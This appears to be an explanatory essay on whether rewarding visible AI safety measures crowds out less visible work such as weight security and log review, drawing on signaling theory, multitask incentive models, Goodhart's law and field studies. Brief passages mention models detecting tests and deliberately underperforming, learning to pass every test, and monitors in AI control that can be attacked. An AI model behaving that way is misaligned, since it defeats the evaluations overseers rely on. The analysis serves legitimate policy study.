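# Visible signals and actual risk reduction in AI safety spending

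## What makes a safety measure visible, costly or useful

Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, spend part of their resources on safety. They study how models misbehave, test new models for dangerous abilities, publish policies on what they will do if a test finds one, and guard their systems against theft. Outsiders can easily see some of this work but can hardly see the rest. Rivals, governments, investors, customers, potential recruits and the public ("observers") judge a developer largely by the part they can see, so a developer that wants their approval has an incentive to spend on visible work. It is an open question whether this incentive makes AI more or less dangerous.

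Suppose a developer has $10 million left in its safety budget, meaning the money, computing power, staff time and delay it is willing to give up for safety. It could hire a research team under a well-known scientist and announce it, or it could repair its internal access controls, the rules and software that determine which employees and programs can reach its models. The announcement would probably bring press coverage and job applications. The repair would bring neither, and its best possible result is that no theft occurs. The team may still be the better use of the money, since good research can reduce risk for every developer that reads it, but the press coverage would come whether or not the research reduced risk.

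### Why observers rely on signals

Observers cannot read a developer's intentions and have little access to its engineering. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, started from this problem in a 2023 brief on AI, noting that private companies lead much of the innovation and that their motives may differ from those of the states that host them. Full openness would create a security risk, because a detailed account of a company's defences would also help a thief. CSET counts this tension between transparency and security among the costs of signalling.

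The standard economic treatment of the problem is Spence (1973). *Job Market Signaling* considers an employer who cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones. It defines a signal as a characteristic that the employer can observe and the applicant can change, such as education. In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone at or above some level *y*\* and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker nets 2 − *y*\* by studying to that level and 1 by not studying, so he doesn't study if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − *y*\*/2 by studying, so she studies if *y*\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education in this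 example makes no one more productive.

A costly signal is an action that informs observers because a sender without the claimed quality would find it too expensive to copy. It depends on a difference in cost between senders who have the quality and senders who don't. Spence showed that when education costs both groups the same, it carries no information, yet everyone may keep acquiring it because employers mark down anyone without it. A more expensive signal isn't necessarily a better one. In Spence's model, raising the education threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 takes more effort from productive workers without improving the sorting. Spence also noted that if education were too productive relative to its cost, everyone would invest heavily in it and it might stop working as a signal. Observers would likewise learn little about a developer from its adoption of a safety measure that is cheap and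 clearly worth having.

Spence's model applies only partly to AI. His job applicants enter the market rarely and have no reputation to protect, whereas there are few frontier developers and observers watch them for years, so reputation can partly replace cost in making a signal credible. Spence's employer also learns after hiring how productive a worker is, and corrects his beliefs. Someone who admires a developer's safety team may never learn whether the team prevented anything, so mistaken beliefs about which measures work can last a long time.

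CSET's brief uses a somewhat different definition, from the study of international relations, under which a signal is costly if the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price for backing down. It describes four mechanisms:

- tying hands, for instance by publicly promising to test models;
- sunk costs, which the sender bears from the start, such as large investments in testing facilities;
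- instalment costs, which fall due over time, such as sustained verification of AI systems;
- reducible costs, paid up front but recoverable later, such as investment in more interpretable models.

Tying hands works only if outsiders can tell whether the developer kept its word. Here, a "public commitment" is a published promise specific enough for outsiders to check, which excludes a promise to "take safety seriously" because it is too vague to break. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) discusses the same weakness as "fakeability", or how easy it is to send the signal without performing the action behind it.

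### Three separate properties

Visibility, cost and usefulness are separate properties, and a safety measure can have any one of them without the others. If a developer burned $10 million in public, everyone would see it and the money would be gone, but no model would be safer. The burning would also be a poor costly signal, because an equally rich but careless developer could do the same just as easily.

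A safety measure is visible if observers can easily see that it exists and judge its size, whether or not it works. Its usefulness, or risk reduction, is how much it lowers the probability or severity of harm compared with not taking it. The table rates eight common measures on these properties. The ratings are rough judgements based on how each measure works, not measurements.

| Measure | Visibility | Cost to the developer | Risk reduction | Where the placement is open to dispute |
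|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute pledge (a promise of computing power for safety research) | High for the promise, low for delivery | High if the developer keeps it | Depends on the research | Usefulness |
| Named safety team | High | Moderate, mostly salaries | Depends on its work and its authority | Usefulness |
| Safety framework (a published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them) | High | Low to write, high if it forces a halt | Depends on whether it changes decisions | Cost and usefulness |
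| Outside audit | High for its existence, lower for its depth | Low to moderate | May catch faults the developer missed | Usefulness |
| Delayed release | High if announced | High, in lost revenue and market position | Buys time for repairs and defences | Usefulness |
| Model-weight security (protecting the files that make up a trained model) | Low | High, in money and slower research | Makes theft harder | Size of the effect |
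| Log review (checking records of what models and staff did) | Low | Moderate, mostly staff time | Catches misuse early, if someone acts on it | Size of the effect |
| Test-environment configuration (sealing off the systems in which models undergo tests) | Very low | Low | Keeps a model under test away from real systems | Size of the effect |

The more visible measures in this list are not necessarily the more expensive ones. A framework is highly visible and takes a few people some months to write, while weight security can be very expensive and almost nobody outside the company will notice it. Some entries split into a promise, which observers can see, and its delivery, which they can't. This distinction matters for OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute.

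Outside audits attract the sharpest disagreement. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* (2026), an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators do more harm than good. Its author claims that test results matter only if a law forces developers to act on them, that no such law exists, and that evaluation work draws effort away from passing one. Evaluators also depend on developers for access to the models. The essay quotes the head of METR, one of the best-known evaluators, who said that its early work was not meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality terms limited whom its staff could warn. Readers replied that relevant laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that lawmakers find it easier to require audits when competent auditors already exist. The point about lawmakers seems right, but it defends audits as preparation for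 regulation rather than as a way to make current models safer.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argues that current assessments of whether models are well-behaved are less reliable than developers' own reports suggest. Models may detect that they are being tested, and some could deliberately underperform, so even a careful, independent audit can miss the problems it was designed to find.

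Delayed release is harder to fake, since the developer forgoes revenue for as long as it waits. It has also become more common. TIME's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) describes leading companies restricting access to their most capable models over fears about cyberattacks and biological research. But a model that the public cannot use may still be running inside the company. Helen Toner of CSET argued in *Fortune* that an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that policy concentrates on tests before release and gives too little attention to the systems that companies use internally. Observers usually learn of the measures at the bottom of the table when something has gone wrong, as in this attack.

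The doubt about named safety teams is whether they have authority. *Beware safety-washing* (2023) lists growing a safety team and featuring it in the media, without giving it much power, as one way a company can overstate its concern. One commenter on the essay thought that people worried about AI had been "far too placated" by the existence of such teams at large companies. That is one person's opinion, but it describes how a team can change observers' behaviour whether or not it changes the company's.

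### Goodhart's law, safetywashing and honest drift

If observers reward visible safety measures because such measures have tended to accompany real care, the reward may weaken that link. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes."

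*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses Manheim and Garrabrant's list of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, only one of which requires anyone to cheat. Suppose investors rank AI developers by the size of their safety teams. Team size is only loosely correlated with care, so the top of the ranking will include some companies that have large teams but are not especially careful (regressional). The correlation may hold among teams of ten to fifty people but fail at five hundred (extremal). Careful companies may hire large teams, but if hiring isn't what makes them careful, pushing a careless company to hire will achieve little (causal). A company may also relabel existing staff as safety researchers to improve its rank (adversarial).

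*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In safety spending, the weak form would waste money and the strong form would increase danger. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed, and that long tails, where very large discrepancies are not vanishingly rare, favour the strong form. Nobody has measured this distribution for safety teams or published frameworks, so both outcomes remain possible and the theorem cannot yet be used to predict which one will occur.

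Safetywashing means presenting work or practices as safer, or as a greater advance in safety, than they are. Adam Scholl proposed the word in a 2022 essay, *Safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, though one reader recalled hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018. Scholl gives the example of the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California but many millions on television advertisements about it. He warns that his source for the figures was hostile to the company. Researchers also use the word more narrowly. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues use it for passing off gains in a model's general ability as progress in safety.

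Scholl did not think all such behaviour was worthless or dishonest. He guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels do a little good on balance, and that some people who put them up sincerely care. *Beware safety-washing* likewise relays a scale that runs from ignorance through stretched good intentions and spin to outright lying.

A company can also drift towards visible work without anyone making a false statement. Spence remarked that an applicant who gets an education "need not think of himself as signaling"; he only has to notice that it pays. At a developer, a manager may back the project that won praise last year, a researcher may choose the topic that leads to a publication, and the engineer who reviews logs may leave for a job where somebody notices the work. Each can believe, perhaps correctly, that their project is useful.

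Wei Dai describes a related drift in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He argues that problems company leaders and policymakers find hard to understand are likely to be hard for researchers and funders too, who therefore neglect them. He also claims that solving the easily understood problems can do harm, because leaders will then deploy a system sooner while the obscure problems remain. Commenters doubted that leaders wait for even the obvious problems to be solved. One objected that the problems people readily understand may, on the whole, be the ones that matter most, in which case moving talent towards obscure problems would waste it. This objection applies to visible measures too. If they also tend to be the most useful, rewarding visible work does much less damage.

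### The claims and the comparison that would settle them

The worry about visible safety spending joins three claims, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for all.

1. Observers reward visibility. They give a developer more credit for a visible measure than for a less visible one that reduces risk by the same amount.
2. Developers respond by shifting effort, so that less visible work falls below what it would otherwise have been. This fall is called crowding out.
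3. The shift leaves risk higher than it would otherwise be.

Observers could reward visibility without any crowding out. A developer's model weights are among its most valuable property, so it may pay to protect them regardless of what the press praises. Crowding out could also happen without raising risk. Suppose a developer would spend $20 million on visible measures and $30 million on less visible ones if left alone, but spends $45 million and $25 million under outside pressure. Less visible work loses $5 million and visible work gains $25 million, so risk ends up higher only if each lost dollar would have reduced risk more than five times as much as each added dollar does. If the total had stayed at $50 million and $5 million had moved from less visible to visible work, risk would be higher if the less visible work reduced risk even slightly more per dollar. The effect on risk therefore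 depends heavily on whether pressure enlarges the safety budget or only rearranges it, and formal models of crowding out differ on this point.

Measuring the effect of pressure on a developer would require comparing it with the same developer without that pressure, not with an ideal developer. If a company has a celebrated research team but neglects its logs, that does not show that the celebration caused the neglect. Without the pressure, the company might have neglected its logs anyway and had no research team either. Rival developers differ in too many other ways to serve as the comparison, and a developer's own past is not much better, because its models, revenue and risks have all changed since.

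## Models of how outside pressure changes safety spending

Nobody can observe the same developer both with and without outside pressure, so the argument that visible safety measures crowd out less visible ones relies heavily on formal models. These models can show what would have to be true for praise to make a developer neglect its less visible work, but they can't show that any real developer neglects it. The main condition is that visible and less visible measures compete for the same resources.

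### Paying for the task that can be measured

The standard model comes from the economics of employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who hires someone for several tasks but can measure only some of them. Their example is the American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought a bonus would make teachers work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed wage because they thought teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and communication to teach the narrow skills on the test.

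In the two-task version, a teacher puts effort *t*₁ into basic skills and *t*₂ into higher-order thinking, at a personal cost *C* that depends on both. The employer sees a noisy measure of *t*₁ and nothing of *t*₂. It pays a fixed sum plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance. As long as the teacher does some of each task, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

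B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. The denominator includes the usual reason for caution about bonuses, which is that a noisy measure (σ²) puts risk on a worker who dislikes it (*r*). C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and the crowding-out argument depends on it.

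If C₁₂ is zero, the tasks don't compete, and the employer can reward the measured one without hurting the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured task, so the employer should lower it. If C₁₂ is negative, each task makes the other easier, so the employer should raise the bonus. When the tasks compete so strongly that B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ exceeds B₁, the formula gives a negative bonus, even if the measured task is worth doing and the measure is perfectly accurate.

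In AI safety, the developer corresponds to the teacher and observers' approval to the bonus. C₁₂ will differ between pairs of measures. A public research team and a log-review team may compete for the same engineers. An outside audit that requires orderly logs may make log review easier, in which case praise for audits would help the less visible work too. Observers who worry about crowding out therefore have a reason to favour visible measures that a developer can't carry out well without first doing the less visible work.

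Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that it can be best to offer no incentive pay at all. In their example, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The job is worthless if the contractor neglects those qualities entirely. Any bonus for punctuality leads him to put all his effort into finishing on time. With a fixed fee he gains nothing by favouring either, so he is willing to divide his time as the homeowner asks.

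This result assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus because, up to a point, he doesn't mind working. That assumption fits a contractor better than an AI company. If a developer would do little safety work without pressure, withdrawing the approval would remove the visible work and might not increase the rest. Observers also can't act together as one employer. A journalist who stopped praising safety teams would have no effect on the investors and recruits who still did.

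Another remedy in the same paper is to group the easily measured tasks into one job and the hard-to-measure tasks into another, with strong incentives only in the first. A developer could likewise keep its log reviewers in a separate group whose pay and promotion don't depend on publicity. That would protect the reviewers' attention but not their budget, because the company's leaders would still divide money between the two groups under the same outside pressure.

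The other remedy is ownership. A contractor who owns his tools looks after them without a bonus because he bears the loss if they wear out. A developer has the same reason to protect its model weights, but less reason to prevent harm to other people, such as an attack by a model that escapes a badly sealed test system. This suggests that pressure for visible work is more likely to draw resources away from test configuration than from weight security. Later researchers used a factory to test the basic prediction about measured and unmeasured work, but applying the economic model to AI developers remains an analogy.

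### Voters who judge competence by results

Weak incentives are hard to arrange when the reward is winning an election. Mani and Mukand (2007), in *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, ask why governments neglect some services that would plainly benefit voters. Their leading example is India, which has avoided famine since independence while chronic malnutrition has persisted. Malnutrition kills far more people, but famine deaths are concentrated in one place and time, and voters hold the government responsible for them.

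In this model, a public good is less visible if its results reveal less about the government's competence. The results may be hard to observe, as with malnutrition, or easy to observe but dependent on many other things. Literacy rates, for example, are easy to look up, but parents and teachers affect them as well as ministers. Visibility can also mean that observers can see that a safety measure exists and how large it is. A developer could provide this second kind of visibility by publishing its whole log-review budget, but observers would still learn little about its competence from a year without a break-in, since perhaps nobody tried to break in.

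In the model, the result for each good is the sum of the government's competence, the resources it puts in, and luck. Luck varies more for the less visible good. Voters see the results but not the competence or the resources, and they want to re-elect a competent government. They therefore give more weight to the result that luck disturbs less. A government that wants to stay in power responds by dividing its resources so that

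(marginal cost of the visible good) / (marginal cost of the less visible good) = σ²(less visible) / σ²(visible)

where σ² is the variance of luck. If luck is twice as variable for the less visible good, the government spends on the visible one until a further unit of it costs twice as much. The value that voters place on each good doesn't appear in this equation. Mani and Mukand point out that the government would spend more on the visible good even if citizens got no benefit from it.

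Voters in this model know that the government favours the visible good and allow for it when they judge the results, so on average the extra spending doesn't improve the government's reputation. The government still can't safely stop, because voters who expect the extra spending would read an ordinary result as a sign of incompetence. Better-informed observers of AI developers would therefore not necessarily end the distortion if they learned only how companies behave, and not how well the companies' less visible measures work.

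More political competition, which the model represents as a higher chance of an election, increases total spending. It also widens the gap between the two goods if they compete for resources and costs don't rise too steeply. Spending on the less visible good may rise by less, stay level or fall. The model's equations imply that it falls if C₁₂/C₁₁, a measure of how strongly the goods compete, is greater than the variance of luck for the visible good divided by the variance for the less visible one. Crowding out in the strict sense, where spending on the less visible good falls, therefore requires both strong competition for resources and a large difference in visibility.

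Mani and Mukand note that Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of weak incentives doesn't carry over to elections, where the winner takes everything. Competition among AI developers is probably only partly winner-take-all. A large government contract may go to one company, but several companies can have good reputations at once.

In a more hopeful extension of the model, competence and spending multiply rather than add, so a competent government gets more out of each unit it spends. Spending on a less visible good can then get stuck at zero. Voters expect no effort and attribute a good result to luck, so the government has no reason to try. If voters expect effort, a good result earns the government credit and the effort becomes worthwhile. The gap in spending between the more and less visible goods grows with political competition up to some level and then shrinks. Mani and Mukand conclude that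 public campaigns could help by raising what voters expect. Observers who regularly asked developers about access controls might have a similar effect, but only if some result eventually showed who had done the work well. A catastrophe that a developer prevented leaves no visible result, unlike the schools and clinics that voters see every year.

### Fixed and flexible safety budgets

The following numbers are an invented illustration, not estimates of any company's spending. Let *v* be spending on visible measures and *h* spending on less visible ones, and let total risk reduction be

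R = 4√v + 8√h

The square roots mean that each extra unit of spending does less good than the one before. Less visible spending has the larger coefficient, so when the two amounts are equal, an extra unit of it does more good than an extra unit of more visible spending.

A developer with a fixed budget of 100 that cares only about risk reduction (*R*) spends 20 on visible measures (*v*) and 80 on less visible ones (*h*), which gives *R* = 89.4. Now suppose observers reward each unit of visible spending with approval that the developer values as much as 5/12 of a unit of risk reduction. The developer then maximises *R* + (5/12)*v* by choosing *v* = 64 and *h* = 36, and *R* falls to 80. If it kept the same split, it would need a budget of 125 to bring *R* back to 89.4.

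If the developer can instead choose how much to spend in total, rewarding visible spending can lower risk. Suppose that each unit spent means giving up 0.447 in other things it values, a figure chosen so that it still spends 20 and 80 when nobody rewards it. A reward of 0.197 per unit of visible spending then raises *v* from 20 to 64 and leaves *h* at 80. R rises to 103.6 on total spending of 144. The best division of 144 would give 107.3, so some of the money is still in the wrong place.

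Real budgets probably lie between these extremes. If the cost of a further unit rises in proportion to total spending, and is the same 0.447 at a total of 100, the reward of 0.197 cuts less-visible spending from 80 to about 65, and R still rises slightly.

| Budget | Reward per visible unit | Visible spending | Less visible spending | Total | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | None | 20 | 80 | 100 | 89.4 |
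| Fixed at 100 | 5/12 | 64 | 36 | 100 | 80.0 |
| Flexible, constant unit cost | 0.197 | 64 | 80 | 144 | 103.6 |
| Flexible, rising unit cost | 0.197 | 45 | 65 | 111 | 91.6 |
| Flexible, rising unit cost | 5/12 | 97 | 42 | 139 | 91.0 |

With these numbers, whether the reward reduces or increases risk depends on whether the safety budget is fixed. In the rising-cost rows, the less visible work shrinks, but total risk reduction still increases.

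The size of the reward also matters. At the best division of spending, the last unit spent on each kind of work reduces risk equally, so moving a few units barely lowers R. With the fixed budget, moving ten units from less visible to visible work lowers R only from 89.4 to 88.8, while moving 44 lowers it to 80. In the rising-cost case, total spending is 28 units higher with the reward of 5/12 than with the smaller reward, but risk reduction is slightly lower.

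The formula assumes that visible work always does some good, which biases it in favour of such work. If visible spending did nothing, rewarding it would waste money under a flexible budget at constant cost, and would increase risk whenever *h* fell. The example also assumes that the developer starts with a perfectly divided budget. A developer that already spent too much on visible measures would lose more safety with each further unit it moved to them. Some of a developer's resources are perhaps also more fixed than others. It can raise money for a new team within months, but it can't quickly train experienced security engineers, and a month of delay used for one safety measure may not be available for another.

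### Pressure from people with different beliefs

Unlike the observers in the example, who reward visible spending in general, real observers reward particular measures, and they may choose badly. Buck Shlegeris discusses this problem in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026). He starts from a simple picture in which a developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety and adopts the measures that reduce risk the most for the usefulness lost. People who want more safety can then invent measures that reduce risk further for the same loss of usefulness, or persuade the developer to give up more usefulness.

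Shlegeris thinks this picture fits a developer that shares the safety advocates' beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because a dangerous rival is a year behind. It can also fit a developer that disagrees with the advocates but bargains with its own staff. Employees who can threaten to quit may win concessions up to some total cost. They can ask for the measures they think most useful and, as insiders, check whether the company carries them out.

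This model fits badly when the pressure comes from regulators, governments, the public or poorly informed staff. Shlegeris writes that the developer then "is optimizing for their satisfaction". A company criticized by employees who haven't thought their opinions through will adopt whatever calms them most cheaply. Outside risk assessors have to concentrate on points they can justify to their own audience, so the developer will work on those. Legislators have to choose safety measures in advance, partly according to what an outsider can verify, while companies lobby to change the text. Whether a developer adopts a measure may then depend more on its legibility (how easily outsiders can understand it) and verifiability than on its safety value. This argument concerns the measures that companies put in place, whereas Wei Dai's argument about legible problems concerns the research that people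 choose.

If Shlegeris is right, increasing a company's safety budget is not a reliable goal, because the extra money may go to safety theatre. He suggests two responses. One is to increase a company's motivation to reduce risk, or at least to appear to, and then steer it carefully towards useful measures. The other is to campaign for specific actions, ranked by both how hard it would be to get a company to take them and how much good they would do. He also favours techniques that still work when a company applies them half-heartedly. His example is AI control, which aims to stop a model from causing serious harm even if it is trying to. He thinks outsiders can evaluate AI control more robustly than attempts to give a model good aims. One reader replied that models are getting better at hacking and that many of the monitors used in AI control can themselves be attacked.

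A cap on the total risk a company may impose would avoid much of this, since the company could meet it by the most efficient means. Shlegeris doesn't expect such a cap to work. He thinks the real annual risk of an AI takeover may reach 10% or 20%, which no regulator would knowingly permit, so a company that claimed to be under the cap would almost certainly have an inaccurate risk assessment. That argument will persuade only people who accept something like his estimate, and he doesn't explain in the essay how he reached it, but his broader point doesn't depend on the estimate.

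The broader point does need observers and safety experts to disagree about what helps. Surveys find little disagreement over broad categories:

- *Experts.* *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports a survey of 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society. Some 98% agreed that companies should carry out risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, usage restrictions and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures. Three stood out: incident reports with sharing of security information, outside audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment.
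- *The public.* The University of Queensland (2026) found that nine in ten Australians supported a similar set of safeguards, including mandatory safety testing, independent audits and incident reporting. In the United States, 1,007 likely voters surveyed for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative on offer. A survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found about 73% in favour of slow, heavily regulated development.

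These surveys are a weak test of Shlegeris's premise. Respondents were mostly saying whether they approved of a safeguard, without having to give anything up for it. The specialists in the 2023 survey agreed on average with all 50 statements, which is little evidence of which ones they would fund first. Nobody asked the public to choose between a celebrated research team and better access controls. Experts and the public could both support "outside audits" while having very different ideas of how deep an audit must go, and a developer can exploit that difference by offering a shallow one. Experts also disagree among themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines where they agree and disagree, and measures how convincing they find different accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

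The bias towards visible work doesn't depend on experts and the public disagreeing. In Mani and Mukand's model, voters know exactly how much they value each good, and the government still favours the visible one because voters can judge its competence better from the results. If experts and the public agreed, that would remove one source of bad choices, but less visible work would still be just as hard to judge.

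### How safety signals lose their meaning

Models of spending hold the reward for a visible measure constant and leave out Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the four mechanisms that the ranking by team size illustrated. The same mechanisms can affect audits, safety tests and frameworks.

The regressional effect can be large. If true safety and audit error are normally distributed with equal variance, a developer that scores ten points above average in an audit is probably only about five points safer than average. Observers can correct for this by discounting high scores, and *Embedded Agency* rates it the easiest of the four Goodhart effects to deal with.

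The extremal effect occurs when a measure that is reliable over its usual range becomes unreliable at extreme values. Among ordinary models, one that fails fewer safety tests probably behaves better, but a model that fails none may simply have learned to recognise when it is being tested. Customers who insist on a perfect record could therefore select for models with that skill.

Regulation could make a visible sign of caution less informative. Suppose that cautious leaders tend to publish safety frameworks. A law that obliges every developer to publish one won't make careless leaders cautious, and observers will no longer be able to use frameworks to tell cautious leaders from careless ones. The law might still reduce risk if the frameworks bind the companies that write them.

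The usual illustration of the adversarial effect is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. If observers praised a developer for the number of dangerous faults it caught before release, its staff could earn more praise by letting easy faults through the early checks and catching them later.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection matters for crowding out because a developer can top a ranking through a lucky audit without shifting any effort. If the top-ranked developer turns out to be less safe than its score suggested, that is not evidence that the ranking changed anybody's behaviour.

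El-Mhamdi and Hoang use their result on long-tailed errors to derive a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, choosing only candidates from well inside the top half may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The danger almost disappears if errors are normally distributed. In that case, their rule would allow picking one candidate out of billions at a correlation of 0.99. There are too few frontier developers for anyone to select the top 1% of them, so the warning applies better inside a company, to a manager who picks one safety project out of a hundred by how favorably the press is likely to receive it.

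Sarita Rosenstock gives a more gradual account in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*. She argues that a signal means whatever tends to be true when people send it, regardless of what the sender intended. Employees may sincerely believe in the ethical principles they write for a company, yet outsiders may learn nothing from the document about how the company will behave. Rewarding signals makes them less informative, especially when they are easy to fake.

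Large-scale deception tends to fail because people stop believing the signal. If many shops sold 2 kg bags of rice as 5 kg, shoppers would ignore the labels. Small changes can go on for much longer, as when manufacturers shrink a product a little at a time. They are easiest with vague terms. "Extensively tested" could come to mean a week of internal checks instead of months of work by outsiders, without any company making a clearly false statement. Rosenstock adds that signals can seem more credible because of where they appear, for instance when a company's claim is in an academic paper. Her proposals include using a variety of signals instead of a single metric, and looking for general evidence that a company is trustworthy rather than checking only whether it kept a particular promise.

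### The cost of honest signals

If signals that require little sacrifice stop being informative, observers might ask for ones that require more. Research on international relations suggests that these will often burden honest senders too. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) compares states that want to seem willing to fight with states that want to seem peaceful. A determined state can publicly threaten to fight over a territory. The threat does it no extra harm, because it intends to follow through and, unlike a bluffing state, will never suffer the political damage of backing down.

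Yoder finds few ways to show good intentions that require equally little sacrifice. A peaceful state can cut its army, but that leaves it more exposed to every other state as well. Peaceful states therefore send only weak signals, which hostile states can copy without giving up much. An audience that punishes a leader for backing down from a threat may also not mind if the leader breaks a promise to cooperate. A rising power's restraint is weak evidence of how it will act later, because even a hostile state has good reason to cooperate until it is stronger.

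An AI developer that wants to show good intentions is in a similar position to a state. Delaying a release costs a careful company revenue and may help a less careful rival. Giving outside testers deep access puts trade secrets at risk. A young company's cooperation with regulators may reflect its dependence on them, and could end once it has the money and political support to resist. The parallel is not exact, because companies answer to courts and customers in ways that states do not. A customer who needs a reliable model may also pay part of the cost of the signal.

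A costly signal can also take money from less visible work even when the developer is honest and observers read the signal correctly. Suppose the invented developer, with its fixed budget of 100, must spend 20 on a signal that convinces everyone but prevents no harm. The best division of the remaining 80 gives R = 80, the same as spending 64 on visible measures and 36 on the rest.

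## Experiments and field studies from outside AI

Applying the models of crowding out to a real company requires knowing how strongly its visible and less visible work compete, and how much harm follows when the less visible work shrinks. Nobody has those numbers for AI developers. Researchers in other fields can sometimes estimate them because they can compare thousands of workers, counties or chemical plants and have counts of outcomes such as defects, votes, toxic emissions and accidents. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and no one keeps a reliable count of the harm that their safety work prevents.

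### Factory workers paid for quantity

The most direct test of the multitask model took place in factories in Fujian, China. For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran nine sessions between 2009 and 2012 at five firms that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The 126 workers packed products or did simple assembly. Managers recorded how many units each person finished, but they inspected no more than 5% of the output for quality and kept no record of who had made a faulty piece. The researchers hired inspectors to check every unit in secret, so they could measure the quality of each worker's output while the workers had every reason to think nobody would trace a mistake to them.

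A session typically lasted three days. After a baseline period, a random half of the workers received a letter offering extra pay for each unit above an hourly target. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard, and then the two groups swapped. The target was on average 24% above normal output, and the bonus was roughly 40% of base pay.

Output rose 25.6% above the baseline with the bonus and 9.4% with the encouraging letter alone, so the money accounted for about 16 percentage points of the increase. The defect rate, the number of mistakes divided by the number a worker could have made, averaged 0.9% at baseline, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. After adjusting for differences between workers and for time effects, Hong and colleagues estimated that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72.4% compared with the letter.

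That increase is large, but it started from a low level. Assuming each unit could have only one defect, a worker who made 100 units at baseline would have produced about 0.9 defects. With the bonus, the same worker would make about 126 units and 2.0 defects. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the factory would lose money only if one defect cost as much as 23 good units. A badly packed wall clock doesn't cost that much, but a flaw in the system that isolates a dangerous AI model might do far more harm than 23 extra pieces of visible safety work do good. A similar shift in effort could therefore do much more damage at an AI developer.

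The trade-off also depended on how the factory normally paid its staff. Among workers on a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. Among workers already paid per piece, output rose by only 3.7% and the change in defects was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues kept this qualification in the version they published in 2018, and they suspect that the piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limit. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the researchers randomized the bonus but not the wage system, and different factories did different tasks. If their explanation is right, though, a developer that has sought publicity for years may react little to more praise, because it has already made most of the shift toward visible work.

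Earlier studies found smaller trade-offs or none, and Hong and colleagues think this is because the employers in those studies could see the unrewarded work. Two of them had previously paid quantity bonuses in one of the same factories, for tasks whose quality the managers could observe, and found no loss of quality. In another experiment, referees at an economics journal were paid to meet a deadline. They worked faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, got no worse, but they wrote slightly shorter reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their names.

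A company can also penalize careless work without rewarding quality directly. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work*, a review of research on performance pay, describes a firm that began paying its windshield installers per windshield. Productivity rose by over 40% within a year, but quality fell. The firm then made installers repair their own faulty work before they could take new jobs. A rule like this works only if faults become visible and can be traced to a person. A leaking windshield meets both conditions, but a log that nobody reviewed may never lead to a visible failure.

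### Voters, disaster relief and preparedness

The factory experiment took the reward for visible work as given, since the researchers paid it themselves. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether American voters reward visible work. They combined data on federal spending, disaster damage and presidential election results for most of the 3,141 US counties across the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They estimated how the vote share of the president's party changed with spending per person on disaster relief and on preparedness measures such as flood control. Their method compares each county with itself over time and removes national swings in the vote.

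Voters rewarded relief spending, but the data showed no detectable reward for preparedness spending. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent.

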